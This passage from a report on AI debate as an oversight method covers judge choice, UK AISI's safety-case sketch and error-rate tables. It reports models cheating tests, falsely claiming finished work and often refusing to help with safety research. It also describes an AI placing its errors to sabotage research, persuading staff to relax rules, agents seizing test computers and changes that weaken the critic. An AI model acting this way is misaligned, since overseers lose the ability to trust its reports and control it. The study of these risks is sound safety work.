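The judge with the best test score is not always the best one to train a model with. Raychev and colleagues found that judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed test, but judges that gave only a verdict usually trained better story-writing models. One judge that scored 79.2% on the test also trained better models than a later version that scored 82.3%. The researchers had another AI judge rate the stories, and a small check with a different one was inconclusive, so the ranking may not match human taste. Still,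 a company should test a judge on answers from a model that has already trained against it.

A good judge also needs the right criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, even with the stronger judge, models marking against the checklist preferred the trained proposer, while models judging the answers as a whole preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. A supervisor with a checklist for speed, passing tests and clear documentation could likewise approve the 500-character shortcut while applying every item correctly.

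The company cannot replace the supervisor with a larger version, but it can have the supervisor judge some examples before reading the proposer's explanation. The supervisor could take some web pages, including a few with identical openings, write down which ones the filter should remove, and then run the filter to see whether it removes the same pages. Someone who could not have written the patch can still do this. For the patch that shifts the classifier's scores, the supervisor may not know how the borderline pages should be classified, in which case the answers written down would only be guesses.

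## The safety case for relying on debate

If the company wanted to make debate the standard check on everything its AI produces, it would need a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a report that argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use such reports. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a Ministry of Defence definition that also requires the argument to be comprehensible, which is difficult when much of the evidence comes from an AI whose work people struggle to follow.

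In 2025, Buhl and colleagues at the institute sketched a safety case for an AI trained by debate. Such a sketch sets out the argument a developer could make and marks where evidence is missing. Buhl and colleagues say their case is not strong with current techniques.

Buhl and colleagues use the example of an agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. Developers send questions to an offline data centre, where the agent works for perhaps 12 hours and does what would take a person one or two weeks. It returns something like a research paper, and the company then resets the data centre. A second copy of the AI discusses ideas with the developers but cannot run code. Buhl and colleagues assume that the AI is not extremely superhuman and exclude questions that involve value judgements. They define honesty as giving correct answers, so an innocent mistake counts against the agent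 as much as a lie.

### An honest best strategy

The debate game must reward honesty, meaning that two debaters who play as well as they can should give correct answers in all but a small share of cases. Nobody has a list of correct answers to the questions that matter, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure, M, in which a judge considers every branch of the tree of possible arguments. M would be far too impractical to run, but if debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and M is nearly always right, then debate is nearly always right too.

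The evidence that debate matches M consists of proofs and is the strongest in the case. But the sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which returns no answer when an argument is unstable. Nobody has measured how many research questions have stable arguments, and a company that got no answer to most of its questions would soon stop using the method. The later protocol from Li and colleagues has a similar limitation. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on the sketch and on prover-estimator debate, told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that obfuscated arguments still had no good solution. He also said nobody could yet prove, even in a simplified model, that the oversight methods now in use would work for a superintelligent AI.

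M itself could also be wrong. It could miss truths that people know only from experience, or accept a false claim because a word changes meaning between branches, as "the iceberg" did in the physics debates. Prover-estimator debate lacks the cross-examination that exposes this trick. Buhl and colleagues hope that a future protocol will combine prover-estimator debate with cross-examination.

### Reaching it in training

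Sequent, a nonprofit that Irving and others founded in 2026, calls debate "useless" if practical training cannot reach the honest strategy. The developer has to show that debaters with realistic computing power can play the honest strategy, that training has converged, and that the result is close to the best possible play.

A developer can see whether the returns from training are shrinking, but it is much harder to show that the debaters have stopped improving because they play well rather than because they are stuck. Buhl and colleagues offer what they call weak evidence on this point: a computer can quickly solve games of this type when all the strategies fit in a table, though a language model's strategies do not. A commenter on the UK AISI forum version of the sketch expects debaters to keep improving with more training, in which case the developer would never see a plateau and would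 not know how much training is enough.

Experiments since 2025 have produced mixed results. Debate training made Google DeepMind's proposer more accurate at mathematics and kept it accurate for longer, but only when the critic had a word limit. Guan and Hou's small models learned little from prover-estimator debate. Irving says that models' accuracy decays after a couple of turns of back-and-forth, while people can debate for hours. The proofs deal mostly with computation, but *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that research on oversight should focus on learning, because an AI's main advantage over people may be the facts it has learned and not its speed of computation.

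The case also needs assurance that the model explores fully in training, which nobody yet knows how to provide.

### Judges whose errors cancel out

In the sketch, a model imitates the human judges, so the developer must show that people judge well enough and that the model imitates them closely enough.

Random errors should average out over training, but errors that follow a pattern will not. The developer could look for such patterns by running trial debates on problems with known answers, such as mathematics. This would not rule out other patterns in research questions, and Buhl and colleagues do not know how low the error rate has to be. They expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

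The confirmation bias that Recchia and colleagues found is worrying, although they tested only simple methods of oversight. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the institute, argues that debaters can steer a dispute towards a judge's blind spots. Voudouris proposes juries of human judges as a partial remedy, provided that the jurors' errors are not too strongly correlated.

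The writer Wei Dai raised a different worry in the discussion of the UK AISI sketch. Debates may lead judges to questions unlike any they have considered before, and the judges may then answer in confusion or need a long time for philosophical reflection. Irving replied that a protocol could report uncertainty whenever its questions drift too far from those people usually get right. The institute's side compared this to Newtonian physics, whose limits began to show long before anyone had a better theory. Judges might similarly recognise that a question is beyond them without knowing the answer. The company would then have to do without some of its AI's knowledge. Wei Dai was not persuaded, because people can see that their philosophical theories fail on some questions but cannot say exactly where the theories hold.

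The reply seems right for the data filter as long as the supervisor knows when an argument is too hard to follow, but it does not help when the supervisor is confident and wrong.

### After deployment

An AI that was honest in training may behave differently when it gets new questions. The proposed remedy is to keep training the AI, using debates to assess its every answer and action and regularly retraining it on the results. A version of the AI trained for the purpose also debates the final paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

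The AI faces the same rewards in use as it did in training, but the developer must still show that the updates come often enough, that they reach every copy of the AI, and that nobody abandons the arrangement. For example, the AI might persuade the staff to relax the rules. A co-author of the sketch conceded in the UK AISI discussion that the sketch had not emphasised the danger of abandonment enough.

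Keeping an AI inside its data centre is also harder than it sounds. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) discusses an incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running the test. A developer should therefore have to show that its data centre is secure, rather than assume it as the sketch mostly does.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that safety cases for AI alignment tend to justify a system after its developers have built it. In established industries, a safety case guides decisions about hazards throughout a system's life. Continued training partly answers this objection, but a company that starts writing its case just before deployment has already made many of the choices that the case should have informed.

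### Many small errors or one disaster

Retraining can correct the AI only after it has made mistakes, so the company must be able to survive them. Buhl and colleagues adopt Paul Christiano's definition of a low-stakes setting, in which

ρ*k*

is small compared with everything at stake. Here ρ is the most that one decision can cost, and *k* is the number of decisions between one retraining and the next. Suppose the worst routine patch costs 20 days of work to find and undo, and the company retrains after every 50 patches. Then ρ*k* is 1,000 days of work, which a company with thousands of engineers can afford. If a single change could ruin the next model, ρ is already close to everything at stake, and retraining more often cannot help.

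Over *T* decisions, the total loss is at most roughly proportional to

ρ*k*√*T* + ρε*T*

where ε is the share of errors that remains after training. The first term is the cost of learning on the job. It grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the cost per decision shrinks. The second term never shrinks in this way. If ε is 1%, it adds up to 0.2 days of work for each routine patch, which is a minor expense. For a change that could cause a disaster, it adds up to 1% of a disaster every time.

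Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about each remaining error and argue that the agent would need many of them to sabotage research. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions, 0.1% of actions are bad, and it takes ten bad actions to produce a convincing false paper. If bad actions occur at random, about one run in nine million will contain ten or more. But in its research agenda, UK AISI warns that the worst case is an AI that controls where its errors fall. Such an AI could take ten bad actions in one run and none in the next nine, and its average would still be 0.1%. The average alone does not rule this out, although resetting the data centre makes it harder for the AI to coordinate its runs.

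In a high-stakes setting, even a low error rate is too high, and the company cannot wait for retraining to correct an error. Some alignment work is inherently like this because, as *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out, people cannot always safely try an idea and see what happens. For example, a company can release a faster search tool and withdraw it if it fails, but it cannot safely release a very powerful AI to find out whether a new training method keeps that AI honest.

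Buhl and colleagues suggest having the AI propose many actions and debating them before it carries any out. They also hope that judges are least likely to miss the most serious errors. They are far from confident in either idea, and they accept that the first would not be enough to make high-stakes uses safe.

### Ten harmful changes in a thousand

Suppose the company's AI submits 1,000 changes, of which 10 are harmful. With a critic's help, the judge catches 80% of the harmful changes and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones.

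| | Harmful | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Accepted | 2 | 891 | 893 |

The judge accepts two harmful changes and delays 99 sound ones. This lowers the chance that an accepted change is harmful from 1% to 0.2%. The assumption that the judge catches 80% of harmful changes is somewhat generous, because in Elasky and colleagues' best programming result, judges still accepted about a third of the wrong programs after a debate.

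This may be good enough for routine patches, since engineers can undo the two bad patches when they notice the damage. The false alarms may be the bigger problem, because more than nine in ten flagged patches are sound. If a second look takes half a day, checking all 107 flagged patches takes about 54 days of work. Catching eight bad patches justifies that only if each would have caused about seven or more days of extra work.

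The same figures are alarming for changes to the AI's own training or oversight. If the company receives 50 such changes a year, it has a nearly 10% chance of accepting at least one that is harmful. A harmful change could also weaken the check itself. Suppose one to the critic's training cuts the judge's catch rate from 80% to 40%. Of the next ten harmful changes, six would pass instead of two, but the company would probably not notice because the number of flags would fall only from 107 to 103.

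The patch to the data filter belongs in the high-stakes group, even though it looks routine, because it determines what data the next model learns from. The company should therefore sort changes by what they affect and not let the proposer do the sorting.

One remedy is to hold several debates and accept a change only if it passes all of them, as the sketch does for research papers. The next table shows how well this works if the debates make independent errors and if they all make the same errors.

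| Debates required | Harmful changes accepted, independent errors | Sound changes held up, independent errors | Harmful changes accepted, same errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 99 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 188 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 268 | 2 |

Real AI judges probably fall between these two cases. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Mixing models from different families did not make their errors independent when they all had the same instructions. These were majority votes on general questions, so the figures do not transfer directly to debate, but they suggest that repeating a debate with similar models adds little.

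### Checking AI-written alignment research

The agent in the sketch might do alignment research, including on how to make its successor safe. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wants to build an AI that does this work as well as people do and that people trust more than themselves. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that Leike considers this much easier than aligning a superhuman AI directly.

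The most detailed doubts come from the group that wrote the sketch. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI-written research could convince a company that a dangerous AI is safe, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Current models also misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished.

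Bowkis and colleagues' main objection to debate is that existing protocols have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain pieces of evidence that depend on one another. Debate usually breaks a claim into steps that fit together by simple logic. But suppose ten papers each support the conclusion that the next AI is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, that chance is 20%. A judge could therefore assess every paper correctly and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

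Some of the smaller questions also require judgment, such as how far the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a much larger one. Breaking up the problem helps only if such questions are easier to judge than the original, and nobody knows whether they are. In the UK AISI discussion, one critic doubted that any debate could settle whether to release the next AI, because the answer depends on how the whole world would react. Another expected two superhuman debaters to compete to manipulate the judge.

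The sketch's defenders reply that debate has its usual advantages: a critic helps the judge, and the dispute is narrowed. They add that a debater can lose the whole debate if one inconsistency is exposed, which makes it harder to hide a lie among many true statements. One co-author expects a period in which AIs are strong enough to do useful research but weak enough for other safeguards to contain them. During that period, debate would help catch subtler sabotage. A sympathetic commenter thought debate would probably work long enough to produce useful research, and urged the team to decide in advance what to ask, because there may be little time once the method works.

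How much debate can help depends on the kind of research. Joe Carlsmith, now at Anthropic, argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that much empirical alignment work resembles normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. Some of it needs even less judgment because benchmarks chosen in advance determine whether a fix works. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), for example, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce problems such as deception and flattery, and are scored this way. Debate seems most useful for individual papers that no benchmark can score but whose data, code and reasoning a judge can check in small pieces. The objection about shared assumptions is much stronger when a judge must decide whether all the papers together show that an AI is safe.

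Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments to narrow that gap. One would test new protocols on non-experts who have to combine related pieces of evidence, in fields where experts can mark the results. In another, an AI would replace a large body of research with a few new papers. These would be scored by how well a second AI could predict the original conclusions from them. People would then have fewer papers to check and fewer hidden connections to consider.

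The institute has also looked for sabotage directly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four leading models as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, although two Claude models often refused to help. This is mildly encouraging about those four models, but the study did not test whether a debate would expose sabotage.

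Much of the work on debate is now moving out of government. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, which offered grants of up to £1 million, is closed to applications and unlikely to run again in a similar form in 2026. Irving and Jacob Pfau, who both worked on the sketch, left the institute to found Sequent. The company plans to automate much of its own alignment research and use mathematical theory to filter out false progress, though its founders are not confident this will work in time.

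The missing evidence would be easier to gather if companies already used debate in their daily work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such an oversight protocol in production.
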